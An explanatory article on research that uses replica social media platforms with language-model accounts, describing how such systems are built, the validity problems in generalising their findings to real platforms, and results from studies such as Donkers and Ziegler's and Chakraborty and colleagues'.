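# Simulated social media with AI participants: what the experiments can and cannot show about real platforms

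## What is a simulated social media arena, and what is it used for?

A simulated social media arena is an imitation social media site that researchers build to experiment on how people behave online. In most recent ones, large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) write the posts for some or all of the accounts.

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, put 122 people into such an arena, one at a time. Each person filled in a questionnaire and then saw a site that looked much like X, with a newsfeed, a box for writing posts and a list of accounts to follow. The other accounts were all arguing about universal basic income. Participants were given ten minutes and told to "use the platform as you normally would use social media" and to form an opinion on the topic. They wrote an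 average of half a comment each. Half of them took five actions or fewer, mostly likes, and about a fifth never liked, commented, reposted or followed.

The other thirty users were all programs. They had generated their argument beforehand, over ten rounds, and posted nothing new while the participant was there, so the participant's comments got no replies. The feed still changed, because the software chose which of the finished posts to show based on what the participant did. The researchers gave the thirty accounts extreme opinions and a confrontational manner for some participants, and milder opinions and a readiness to admit doubt for the rest. A second questionnaire asked how heated and how divided the discussion had seemed, and the researchers then told everyone that the accounts were programs.

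A site like this is a replica platform, a working imitation of a social media site that researchers build and control and that people can take part in. An AI participant is an account run by a large language model that posts, replies or reacts in a discussion with people. Donkers and Ziegler's thirty accounts only partly fit this definition, because they had finished posting before people joined. In many other experiments, the accounts reply to people during the discussion.

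### How a language model becomes an account

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it has no account, keeps nothing from one request to the next, and produces text only when another program calls it. An agent is the model plus the software that fills these gaps. The software stores a persona (a written identity for the model to play) and a memory of what has happened so far. It also assembles the prompt (the text the model receives) and applies a rule for when the account acts.

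In Donkers and Ziegler's system, the persona consists of a username, a short biography, a personality description and an opinion, stored as a number from −1 (against basic income) to +1 (for it). The memory is a list of recent interactions, and the oldest drops out when the list is full. When an account is due to post, the software turns the persona and memory into sentences, for example that the account holds a strong negative opinion, is passionate, and recently disagreed with a certain user. If the opinion is above 0.7 or below −0.7, the prompt also includes instructions to use emotional language and treat the other side as a threat. If it is between −0.3 and 0.3, the instructions are to express balance and uncertainty. In each round, chance determines whether an account posts, and six accounts that the researchers made "influencers" have a higher probability of posting.

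A formula governs the likes, comments and reposts:

P = p × [(1 − w) + w × ψ] × ρ

Here P is the probability that an account reacts to a post, and p is a base rate for that kind of reaction. The term ψ grows with the strength of the account's opinion, and w sets the weight of that strength. The term ρ depends on the distance between the account's opinion and the post's stance. With the published settings, an account with an opinion of 0.8 has a ρ of about 0.83 for a post at 0.7 and about 0.001 for a post at 0.3. For a post at −0.7, ρ is almost equal to another parameter, which the researchers set to zero for likes and above zero for comments and reposts. So accounts like posts they agree with, argue with posts they strongly oppose, and ignore posts that differ moderately from their opinion. The language model writes the text and estimates each post's stance, but the quarrelsomeness comes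 from the researchers' formula and prompt.

Donkers and Ziegler (2025) explain in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, a longer account of the system, that when an agent reacts to a post, the model estimates the post's stance from the text alone. The software never looks up the author's hidden opinion number, so a person can join in without supplying one.

Other rules for when to act are much simpler. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) gave a turn to one of four agents, chosen at random, after every two human comments. In *VIRENA*, Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi (2026) describe a University of Zurich system of the same name that imitates Instagram, Facebook, Reddit, X, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researcher fills in a form with a persona, the events that trigger a reply, and a delay in seconds. The form also has a switch between "Human" and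 "Bot", which makes the account sound like an ordinary user or an openly artificial one.

### From scripted feeds to mixed crowds

Replica platforms are older than language-model agents. The best-known early one is Truman, which researchers at Cornell University introduced in 2018. According to Cornell Social Media Lab's *The Truman Platform*, each participant is alone in a separate copy of the site, believes the other users are real, and sees the same scripted "actors" as everyone else in the same condition. Masur, DiFranzo and Bazarova (2021), in *Behavioral contagion on social media*, used Truman to run EatSnap.Love, a site for sharing pictures of food, and test whether people show their faces more when others do. In one study, people scrolled through a snapshot of about fifty posts and then said what they would be likely to share. In the other, they used the live site for two days while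 the researchers recorded what they posted.

The snapshot is an example of a replica feed, a simpler imitation in which one person scrolls through prepared posts and can often like or share them. Much of the research on misinformation now uses replica feeds. Earlier studies were cruder, and typically showed people a headline and asked how likely they would be to share it. Butler, Lamont and colleagues (2023), in *The (Mis)Information Game*, objected that people may answer in ways that make them look good, and that in practice a person either shares a post or doesn't. Their replica feed has buttons for liking, disliking, sharing and flagging posts, and each choice can change the participant's simulated follower count and credibility score. The feed in Epstein and Lin's *Yourfeed* (2022) also measures how long a person looks at each post.

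Language models let the other accounts reply to whatever a participant writes. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026), 2,282 American adults downloaded an app called Spark Social and spent fifteen minutes discussing energy and climate. Each participant interacted only with six AI accounts, including a well-informed climate scientist and an overconfident vegan student. This design keeps much of Truman's experimental control because everyone starts from the same feed and no participant's session can affect another's.

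Putting several people and several agents into one discussion gives up some of that control so that people can talk to each other. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with 221 students in nine Reddit-like threads about Thanksgiving. The students came and went over four days and read what earlier participants had posted. *Truman Agents*, a later version of Truman by the DesignAI Group at Cornell, also lets several people log on to one feed, alongside scripted characters and characters driven by a language model.

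Other arenas have no human participants. OASIS, a 2024 simulator, runs up to a million agents on an imitation of X or Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) describes Moltbook, a public Reddit clone where only agents post, which opened in January 2026. All-agent runs are cheap to repeat, so they are useful for trying out a design. But they show how models behave, and adding more agents doesn't make that evidence of how people would react. For this reason, Chakraborty and colleagues recruited students after simulating thousands of comments.

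### Building one

The Public Discourse Sandbox, from the University of Notre Dame, is an example of a purpose-built site. It works roughly like X, with posts of up to 280 characters, hashtags, follows and a chronological feed. In *Public Discourse Sandbox*, Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues (2025) explain that a researcher creates an experiment, uploads the ethics board's approval and invites participants by email. To add an AI account, the researcher writes a persona prompt and enters a language model's web address and access key. Every post by a person then sends a signal to the selected agents. Each agent runs separately, and the researcher's instructions and the persona determine whether it acts or stays silent. When an agent replies, the software builds a prompt, the model writes the text, and the reply appears in the thread. Everyone who signs up learns that some accounts may be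 bots, but the bots need not be labeled.

Deliberate Lab, from Google DeepMind, handles live group chat and does not imitate any particular site. Researchers assemble an experiment from ready-made stages such as surveys, chats, elections and payments. In *Deliberate Lab*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulties of getting a model to pass as a member of a group. At first the agents replied to nearly every message, so the developers made the model fill in a field saying whether it should respond. When several agents were ready to speak, the software picked one at random. Faster models later swamped the conversation, so the developers added a typing speed to slow them down. Agents with names like "Anonymous Bear" made puns about bears until the developers added an instruction to the default prompt to ignore their names.

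The public version of Deliberate Lab drew 88 experimenter accounts and 9,195 participants in a year. Of 222 experiments from the last six months, only 28 had a language model set up as a participant, and 60 had one as a mediator. About three quarters of the 222 never had a participant join, and most of those were probably trial runs.

The third route is to use existing social network software. Mastodon is free software, similar to Twitter, that anyone can install on their own server and close to outsiders. Bots post through its programming interface. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) describes a private Mastodon server where bots running on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, discussed politics with people. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, also used Mastodon, and did not tell people how many of the accounts were bots. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social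 Media Environments* (2024) reports that the *LLMs Among Us* experiment had 30 bots and 36 people, and that the bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses, or about 85%. The people also played personas, which the researchers had written in the same format as the bots' prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people talk when they speak for themselves.

### Random assignment and effect sizes

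An arena becomes an experiment when researchers run at least two versions of it and randomly assign participants to them. In Neubrander and colleagues' study, the control group, which served as the baseline for comparison, used an app with the prompt "What's on your mind?" and a Like button. A second group got a welcome message that encouraged curiosity. A third got the same message, the prompt "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button in place of Like. The six AI accounts had the same instructions throughout.

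Random assignment matters because people who would choose an app about curiosity are probably curious already. It makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If the groups later differ by too much to be luck, the difference must come from the treatment, which is what the researchers changed. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

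Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the difference between two groups' averages into a standardised effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. In Donkers and Ziegler's experiment, people rated the emotionality of the hostile discussion at 3.58 out of 5 and that of the mild one at 2.44. Dividing the difference of 1.14 by the standard deviation of about 0.75 gives a standardised effect of 1.53. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so this effect is very large. That is unsurprising, because the researchers had instructed the hostile accounts to write emotionally. The study found no statistically significant effect on opinions about basic income itself.

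Group discussions complicate the statistics because people in the same thread influence each other. As a result, 221 students in nine threads provide much less independent evidence than 221 students who each took part alone. VIRENA handles assignment by gathering people in a waiting room and sending the whole group to one randomly chosen condition. Chakraborty and colleagues placed each newcomer in the thread with the fewest people, which keeps the threads even in size but is not strictly random.

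### Why researchers use a copy

Researchers build these arenas mainly because real platforms are largely closed to them. An experiment on the effects of a platform's features generally needs the platform's cooperation, which is rare, as Allen and Tucker (2025) observe in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*. Even observational data has become expensive. Neubrander and colleagues put the cost of full research access to X or Reddit at tens of thousands of dollars. Such data can show that people who see more partisan posts are more partisan, but not which came first. To get round this problem, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) built a private Mastodon server for *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*. Some groups spent three days of discussion alongside six accounts that the researchers secretly ran, which posted prepared left-wing or right-wing talking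 points without any use of AI. A control group held its discussion without these accounts.

A replica also gives researchers better records than an outsider could get from a commercial site. VIRENA logs when each participant saw each item, how long they attended to it, and every reaction, including those they later removed. Consent is easier to get in a replica, where everyone has signed a form, though the form may be vague about which accounts are artificial. On a public platform, people who encounter an experimental account usually haven't consented. Radivojevic and colleagues cite the example of University of Zurich researchers who secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit.

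Most of the work concerns misinformation, moderation, polarisation and the design of buttons and feeds. Some of it lets people test tools or practise skills before using them on real platforms. One group used Deliberate Lab to test an AI moderator "before we unleash a bot on the actual public internet", and Truman Agents includes scenarios in which young adults practise standing up to cyberbullies.

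Nearly all of these uses depend on inferring what people will do on a real platform from what they did in a simulated one. Suppose a new prompt gets people to ask more questions in Spark Social. Random assignment supports the claim that the prompt caused the increase for paid volunteers, over fifteen minutes, among six AI accounts whose instructions kept them largely civil. A company or regulator wants to know what the prompt would do on X, over months, among strangers who may be hostile. For that, the effect has to transfer, meaning that it reappears on the real platform, at least in the same direction and preferably at a similar size. Psychologists call this a question of external validity, and random assignment inside the replica does not answer it. Neubrander and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their effect would last on a real platform, and Hoes and colleagues warn that effects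 found in VIRENA may not generalise to the sites it imitates.

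## What does it mean for an experiment to be valid?

Validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from an experiment, so the same experiment can be good evidence of what a prompt did in Spark Social and poor evidence of what it would do on X. Psychologists have names for the ways such conclusions go wrong, and several come from a guide to research on school teaching.

### Cause, reach and label

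The psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957, before he and Stanley published their guide, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity is how far a study shows that its treatment caused the difference it measured. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings.

Suppose a researcher surveys some people, lets them use a replica platform for a week, and surveys them again. If their opinions have changed, the cause may be the platform, the week's news, or the first survey, which got them thinking about the topic. A randomly assigned control group accounts for the news and the first survey, because its members are exposed to both. But random assignment doesn't protect against dropout, as Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) point out in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental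 Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. If hostile accounts drive away the most sensitive participants, those who stay in the hostile condition will be less sensitive than the control group, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

Unusual participants are a problem for external validity only if what makes them unusual also changes the size of the treatment's effect. Statisticians call this an interaction. Campbell and Stanley imagine a researcher whom nine school systems turn away and a tenth accepts. The tenth probably has higher morale than the rest. If high morale raises every pupil's score equally, treated or not, the difference between the groups stays the same. But if the new teaching method works better where morale is high, the experiment will overstate how well it works in the other schools. Similarly, it doesn't matter that people who volunteer for a curiosity app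 are more curious than average, unless curious people also respond to the app differently.

A 1979 revision of the scheme added construct validity, which is how well a treatment or measure captures the thing it is named after. (It also added statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether there is a statistically reliable difference at all.) Donkers and Ziegler's hostile accounts, which had both extreme opinions and a confrontational manner, made the discussion feel more emotional. But if the researchers call the treatment "polarisation", a critic can accept that the accounts had this effect and still argue that their rudeness caused it, and that a civil argument between extremists would have felt quite different.

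The same problem arises with outcomes. Shadish and colleagues describe an experiment in Boston, Athens and Paris on whether people cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners. It used five measures, including giving directions, posting a lost letter and passing up a chance to cheat a stranger out of money. The small favours and the chances to cheat gave different results, so the experimenter had to split "cooperation" into two concepts. "Engagement" on a replica platform could easily need the same kind of split, since a signed reply takes more effort than a like and exposes the writer.

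Shadish and colleagues also apply construct validity to people and settings. For example, it would be doubtful to label the people in *LLMs Among Us* "ordinary users", because they played assigned personas. Shadish and colleagues also warn against confusing the distinction between laboratory and field experiments with the one between internal and external validity. A field experiment is a randomised experiment carried out where the behaviour normally happens, but its results may not generalise either, since an effect found on Reddit may be absent from Instagram.

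### Generalising is guesswork

Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between two randomly assigned groups. No comparable calculation exists for external validity. Campbell and Stanley argue that, strictly speaking, an experiment demonstrates its effect only under the conditions that both groups shared, including the barometric pressure and the position of the stars. Researchers generalize beyond those conditions by guessing which of them matter. They have learned from experience that weighing an iron bar before an experiment doesn't affect the result, while the bar's orientation in a magnetic field may affect it a lot. In experiments with pupils, researchers don't worry about magnetic fields, but a test at the start can change how the pupils respond to a lesson.

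The guesses get safer as the experiment gets closer to the case of interest, because events that are near each other in time, place and measured qualities tend to follow the same laws. They call nature "sticky" for this reason, and therefore want experiments to be as similar to the conditions of application as internal validity allows.

Their model was a 1958 study by Page. Seventy-four teachers in twelve school systems marked an ordinary test and rolled a die to decide which pupils would get written comments. The pupils who got comments did better on the next ordinary test. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew an experiment was going on, so they could not change their behavior to suit it. A company that changes the feed for a random tenth of its users can run much the same kind of experiment. An outside researcher usually can't, and has to choose between a setting they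 control and a setting people actually live in. Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith called this the basic dilemma of the experimental social psychologist.

Researchers can also check whether a condition explains a result by changing that condition. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter at Yale University told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. To test whether people obeyed because Yale impressed them, Milgram moved the study to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, under the name of an invented research firm. Obedience fell only slightly, so Yale's prestige had contributed something, but people obeyed without it too.

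### Looking real and feeling real

The usual complaint about laboratory experiments is that they are artificial. Aronson and Carlsmith responded in 1968 by distinguishing two kinds of realism that the complaint confuses. Mundane realism is how closely events in the study resemble events in ordinary life. Experimental realism is how much the situation involves the participants, so that they take it seriously and it affects them.

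*The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025) illustrates the difference between mundane and experimental realism with a procedure called Cyberball. A participant plays catch on a computer with two other players, both of them programs, which after a few throws pass the ball only to each other. Mundane realism is low because strangers rarely shut anyone out of an online ball game in daily life. But experimental realism is high because participants believe that two people have rejected them, find it intensely unpleasant, and think measurably less well as a result.

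A replica platform can easily have the opposite profile. A familiar feed and the right buttons give it mundane realism, meaning that it looks like life, but they can't make anyone care. People care about a post because they think someone will read it, because an insult came from a person who meant it, or because a colleague might see what they wrote. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that generalisability depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, rather than on the setting's mundane realism. Donkers and Ziegler's site looked much like X, but anyone who commented there got no reply.

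More involvement is not always better. Aronson and two co-authors later added psychological realism, which is how far the mental processes in a study match those in everyday life. Wilson and colleagues consider it more important than mundane realism. In their example, a study of boredom should not grip its participants. People also do much of their scrolling with only half their attention. Someone who reads every post in a replica feed carefully because a researcher is paying them is more involved than a person looking at a phone on a bus, but their behavior may be worse evidence of what the person on the bus would share.

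Imagined choices are a poor guide to real ones for a related reason. Wilson and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which participants had twenty seconds to decide whether to let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button that would send the shock to a single mouse. (The participants believed the shocks were real, but no mouse received one.) 84% pressed the button, while 66% of people who only read a description of the study said they would. This supports the move in misinformation research from asking people what they would share to giving them a share button, although sharing is still partly imaginary if no friend will see the post.

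### Sampling situations as well as people

Many researchers would call most of this ecological validity. The term now usually means how closely a study's materials, tasks and setting resemble those the researchers want to learn about. One encyclopedia entry, *Realism, Experimental*, treats it as a synonym for mundane realism. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the mid-twentieth century, meant something narrower and measurable.

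*The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* explains Brunswik's idea with the example of judging a person's age. An observer can't see age directly, so they rely on cues such as grey hair. The ecological validity of a cue is the correlation between the cue and the person's true age. A separate correlation measures how heavily the observer relies on the cue, and a sensible observer relies most on the most valid cues. For Brunswik, then, ecological validity was a property of a cue in a particular environment, not of an experiment.

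The original sense is useful for replica platforms. Emotional language is a cue that an account holds an extreme opinion. Donkers and Ziegler's prompts link the two, which makes the cue very reliable in their replica. It is presumably less reliable on X, because some extremists write calmly and some moderates rant. A participant who infers extremism from an angry tone will be right more often in the replica than on the platform, and the experiment's findings about how people judge each other may depend on this difference.

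According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik objected that ordinary experiments routinely reduce the world to a few hand-picked variables and combine them in ways that do not occur naturally. He also accused psychologists of a double standard, because they sample people to generalise to a population but don't sample situations. His remedy was representative design, in which the researcher first specifies the situations that the conclusion is about and then samples them, as a pollster samples voters.

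By this standard, Neubrander and colleagues sampled 2,282 people but only one situation, with six particular AI accounts and 15 minutes on energy and climate. Chakraborty and colleagues had nine threads, but all were about Thanksgiving. Recruiting another thousand people would make the estimate of the effect in the same situation more precise, but wouldn't show whether the effect holds in others. A representative design might draw a hundred discussions from a real platform, reproduce their mix of topics, sizes and tones, and put each participant into a different one. Language models make this easier than it was in Brunswik's day because software can generate a new set of accounts for each session.

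Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace how later psychologists confused ecological validity with representative design and then let both terms become vague. They object that researchers now use "ecological validity" to dismiss experiments without defining it or explaining how they judged it. Calling a study "unnatural" is no clearer. At the end of the nineteenth century, Wesley Mills rejected Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes because a boxed cat could not behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had never said specifically what was wrong with the boxes.

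Holleman and colleagues also criticise the term "the real world". They discuss a study of where people look while baking a cake together. The bakers seldom looked at each other, and the researchers concluded that they could not generalise from this to how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that no such category of behaviour exists. They would rather speak of cake-baking attention than real-world attention, and compare it with attention in waiting rooms and at garage sales.

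Naming the context a claim applies to is useful in this field, because "real social media" covers both a family WhatsApp group and the replies under a senator's post. Somebody could check a claim about American adults who reply to strangers' political posts on X over three months. But naming the context doesn't reveal which of its features matter. To work that out, a researcher still needs a theory, or at least some experience with similar cases.

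### When resemblance is beside the point

All this assumes that an experiment is supposed to resemble something in the world, an assumption Mook disputed in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He argued that many experiments are not attempts to generalise to the world, and that critics who fault them for artificiality have mistaken their purpose.

One purpose of an experiment is to test a theory. In the 1950s Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and the other covered in terry cloth. Theories at the time implied that the infants would prefer whichever mother supplied milk. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one supplied the milk. It didn't matter that the cage resembled nothing in a monkey's natural life or that Harlow had not sampled wild monkeys, because the theories made a prediction about what would happen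 in the cage, and the prediction was wrong.

Another purpose of an experiment is to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Milgram's volunteers faced a situation that no one meets in daily life, but few people had thought that ordinary adults would obey orders to that extent under any circumstances. Mook adds that artificiality sometimes makes a finding stronger, as when an effect appears under conditions that should have suppressed it. An experimenter may also want conditions that exist only in the laboratory.

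Replica platforms are well suited to this kind of work. A single replica in which labelled bots change people's minds would refute the claim that people never change their minds in response to an account they know is a program, however odd the site. A replica can also let a designer see how people behave when every stranger they meet is civil, a condition no large platform offers. Donkers and Ziegler's experiment likewise shows that a crowd of programs can make a discussion feel heated to a person who has been there for ten minutes.

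Wilson and colleagues find Mook's position persuasive but think researchers should still keep external validity in mind. Theories matter because they apply to many situations. Harlow's monkeys are famous because attachment also matters to humans, and Milgram's results would be a curiosity if the same processes never occurred outside his laboratory.

Mook's defence covers a researcher who uses a replica of a platform to test a theory of persuasion, but it doesn't cover a recommendation that platforms adopt the design. That recommendation, like a regulator's forecast, needs the effect to transfer to a particular site, and showing that a prompt can work somewhere doesn't establish that.

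### People, treatments, outcomes and settings

Researchers who do want to forecast seldom examine carefully whether their results apply beyond the experiment. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) reviewed the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 and found that only 11% included a formal analysis of external validity. In their framework, the researcher names a target and compares it with the experiment on four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and settings. We can't judge whether an experiment is valid without naming a target, because no experiment is valid for every target.

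People usually go through several stages of selection before they take part in a study. Shadish and colleagues cite an American job-training experiment for adults with intellectual disabilities in which 5% of those invited volunteered, and the organisers then screened out two thirds of the volunteers. The training raised earnings, but the participants were unusually willing to take part.

A treatment's effects depend on how long it lasts and how many people receive it. An experiment in New Jersey guaranteed families an income for three years. A later one in Seattle and Denver guaranteed some families an income for twenty years, because its organisers suspected that people would act differently if they could count on the money for longer. Similarly, fifteen minutes with a new button may not show how people would use it if they expected to keep it. Some treatments work by changing what a community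 regards as normal, which they can't do when only a few hundred people receive them. If everyone on X had a "Thought-provoking" button, for example, people might start writing posts to get clicks on it.

As an example of how outcomes can differ, Egami and Hartman describe a laboratory experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear discourages dissent. The researcher could not ethically measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she recorded whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan and asked them about riskier acts. In a replica, an opinion reported just after the session similarly stands in for what the person posts under their own name a month later.

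The setting can weaken an effect or change how it comes about. Shadish and colleagues mention a programme for drug users that worked in the countryside and failed in cities, perhaps because drugs were easier to get there. They also imagine an insurance scheme that cuts costs in both nonprofit and profit-making hospitals, but does so by removing managers in the first and reducing patient care in the second. Time is also part of the setting. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that online life changes so fast that findings about it go out of date, a problem he calls temporal validity. An accurate replica of X as it was two years ago may therefore not show how X works now.

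### Reweighting, and what it assumes

Differences between people are the easiest to correct, at least on paper. Take an invented example. A new prompt raises people's scores on a civility scale by 6 points if they are heavy users of social media and by 1 point if they are light users. In the experiment, 80% of participants are heavy users. The average effect is each group's effect multiplied by its share:

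0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 points

On the platform, only 30% are heavy users, so the same two effects give a different average:

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 points

The experiment measured both groups correctly but still overstated the platform's average by a factor of two. To correct this, the researcher weights each participant by their group's share on the platform divided by its share in the sample. Heavy users get 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, and light users get 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000, the 200 light users now carry 70% of the total weight, and by a standard approximation the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from 390 people.

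The calculation is legitimate if, among heavy users, those who joined the experiment respond to the prompt just as strongly on average as those who didn't, and if the same is true of light users. Egami and Hartman state the assumption in general form:

Y(1) − Y(0) ⫫ S | X

Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it, so the difference is the treatment's effect on that person. S records whether the person is in the experiment, and X stands for the characteristics the researcher measured, here heavy or light use. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". Once X is known, knowing whether a person is in the experiment does not help predict how the treatment affects them. The sample must also include some of every relevant kind of person, because weighting cannot make up for a group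 that is absent.

Random assignment does not make this assumption true, and the data from the experiment can't confirm it. Suppose the heavy users who volunteer are unusually sociable and respond by 6 points, while heavy users in general respond by 2. Then the true average on the platform is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.3 points, about half the reweighted estimate. Measuring sociability and adding it to X would help, but only if the researcher had thought of it. Even perfect weights correct only for differences between people. If the prompt works among polite AI accounts but fails among hostile strangers, the reweighted estimate applies only to a platform of polite AI accounts.

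A less ambitious forecast covers only the sign of an effect, meaning whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome. Egami and Hartman distinguish generalising an effect's sign from generalising its size. In the example, both groups respond positively, so the average effect is positive whatever the mix of users, even though its size can be anywhere from 1 to 6 points. If light users had instead found the prompt patronising and become less civil by 3 points, the experiment would have shown an average gain of 4.2 points, but the average on the platform would have fallen by 0.3.

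Shadish and colleagues think direction is often the right standard. In many of the research reviews they had seen, studies agreed on the direction of an effect but differed widely on its size, and most theories predict only the direction. Policymakers can accept a benefit that varies in size from place to place, but they fear a policy that helps in some places and does harm in others. Size matters more when the treatment is expensive. A platform that would lose advertising revenue from the prompt might accept the loss for a 5-point gain in civility but not for a 1.3-point gain.

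Egami and Hartman recommend testing an effect's direction by varying the study on purpose, then using a statistical test that combines the results and estimates in how many of the variations the effect has the predicted sign. One of their examples used four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark to test a theory of how voters excuse their own party. Someone with a replica platform could vary the topic, the tone of the AI accounts, the length of the session and the measure of civility. An effect that kept its sign throughout would be more likely to hold on X than one that appeared in only one version, though all the evidence would still come from a replica.

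## What have people done when AI participants joined a replica platform?

When AI accounts join a discussion on a replica platform, people notice what the accounts are like, reply to some of them, and tend to raise a wider range of points. There is little sign that they enjoy the discussion more. The evidence comes mostly from four research projects, and some findings are much better supported than others. The smallest project had 122 people, each the only human among many AI accounts, and the largest had more than 4,000 people in small chat groups.

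### A hostile crowd and a mild one

Donkers and Ziegler tested six conditions. They made the thirty accounts either hostile or mild, and the posts in the feed were either evenly split for and against basic income, 70% for, or 70% against. About twenty people saw each combination, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

People rated the hostile discussion as much more emotional than the mild one (an effect of 1.53) and more polarised (4.46 out of 5 against 3.35, an effect of 1.36), and they saw much less doubt in its posts (2.07 against 2.90, an effect of −1.26). These ratings are close to a manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed the treatment. The polarisation questions, for example, asked whether users "expressed extreme views". A small effect would have meant that the software had failed or that participants were not reading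 the posts.

The ratings of bias are more informative. The hostile and mild discussions used the same three mixes of posts, yet people found the hostile one more one-sided (3.51 against 2.92). The gap was widest when 70% of the posts favoured basic income (3.83 against 2.68). Perhaps hostility makes people notice a slant they would otherwise miss. But the mild feed also had less slant to notice, because its accounts' opinions all lay close to zero on the scale from −1 to +1, even when 70% of the posts counted as "in favour". The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

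Opinions about basic income barely moved in five of the six conditions, with the average person becoming more opposed by 0.02 to 0.10 points on a five-point scale. In the sixth, where hostile accounts argued mostly against basic income, the shift was 0.41 points. Overall, the difference between the hostile and mild crowds fell just short of statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065), and the usual threshold is 5%.

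This is weak evidence that hostile crowds don't change opinions. The observed standardised effect was about 0.3, and an experiment with about 61 people facing each kind of crowd will often miss an effect of that size, though it has a good chance of detecting one of 0.5.

The tone of the accounts may also have affected how much people commented. Participants wrote an average of 0.77 comments among the mild accounts and 0.28 among the hostile ones, a statistically significant difference. Donkers and Ziegler caution that most participants had moderate views on basic income, so they may have been less comfortable in a hostile argument than people who seek one out on X. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers made ten comparisons, covering five measures of activity and two treatments, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will cross the 5% threshold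 by luck. Activity was also very uneven. The busiest person took 56 actions, and a few people that active can shift an average based on twenty people.

Donkers and Ziegler report 122 participants, and their tests of how people perceived the discussion fit that number, but other figures in the paper imply a larger sample. They report 946 actions at an average of 6.91 per person, which implies about 137 people, and their percentages for gender and age fit a sample of 140. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps some people used the site but never finished the second questionnaire. If so, and if more of them had met the hostile crowd, the ratings would be missing the people who found it most unpleasant.

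### Answering people who would have been ignored

Unlike Donkers and Ziegler, Chakraborty and colleagues let their AI accounts reply to people, because getting no replies is a common reason people give up on an online community.

The 221 students, all on a marketing course, took part for extra credit. Each had to post at least one comment about Thanksgiving and stay for six minutes. Three threads had no AI, three had generic agents with no particular identity, and three had agents with personas that combined an age, a gender and a writing style drawn from real Reddit users. The agents' comments looked like everyone else's. All the students had learned from the consent form that AI agents might be present, and most students in every condition later said they thought their thread included an AI.

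In the threads without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with generic agents and 21% in threads with persona agents.

This is a big change, but it is largely built into the design. With a turn after every two human comments, the agents ended up answering roughly two thirds of the students. The students themselves did not become noticeably more talkative:

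| | No AI | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Words per comment | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |

If anything, the generic agents may have drawn some replies away from other students. These agents asked questions in 68% of their comments. When one student wrote about a family dog that had eaten the Thanksgiving meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and the student continued the story. The persona agents talked about themselves, using "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for the generic agents. Students answered 31% of the generic agents' comments and 24% of the persona agents'.

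Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a fast reply keeps people in the discussion. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who got one later had typically left. Nobody in the threads without AI got a reply within five minutes. The last row of the table seems to conflict with this argument, because if fast replies kept people posting, more students should have posted a second time in the threads with AI.

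A likely explanation is that fast replies went more often to students who were going to post a lot anyway, rather than to students at random. Human comments triggered the agents' turns, so a student who posted several times in quick succession was more likely to set one off.

The students rated the experience similarly across conditions, except that those with generic agents felt more heard, averaging 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.5 without AI. Students with persona agents also averaged 4.5, although fewer of them had gone unanswered than in the generic-agent group. So getting a reply doesn't seem to be enough to make people feel heard. It may help if the reply asks a question about what they said.

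### Why threads are the units, not people

Students in the same thread influenced each other, so the 221 students are not 221 independent observations. If one student tells a good story about a dog, others may respond with stories about their own pets, and everyone who arrives later finds a livelier thread. The whole thread then does well for a reason unrelated to AI.

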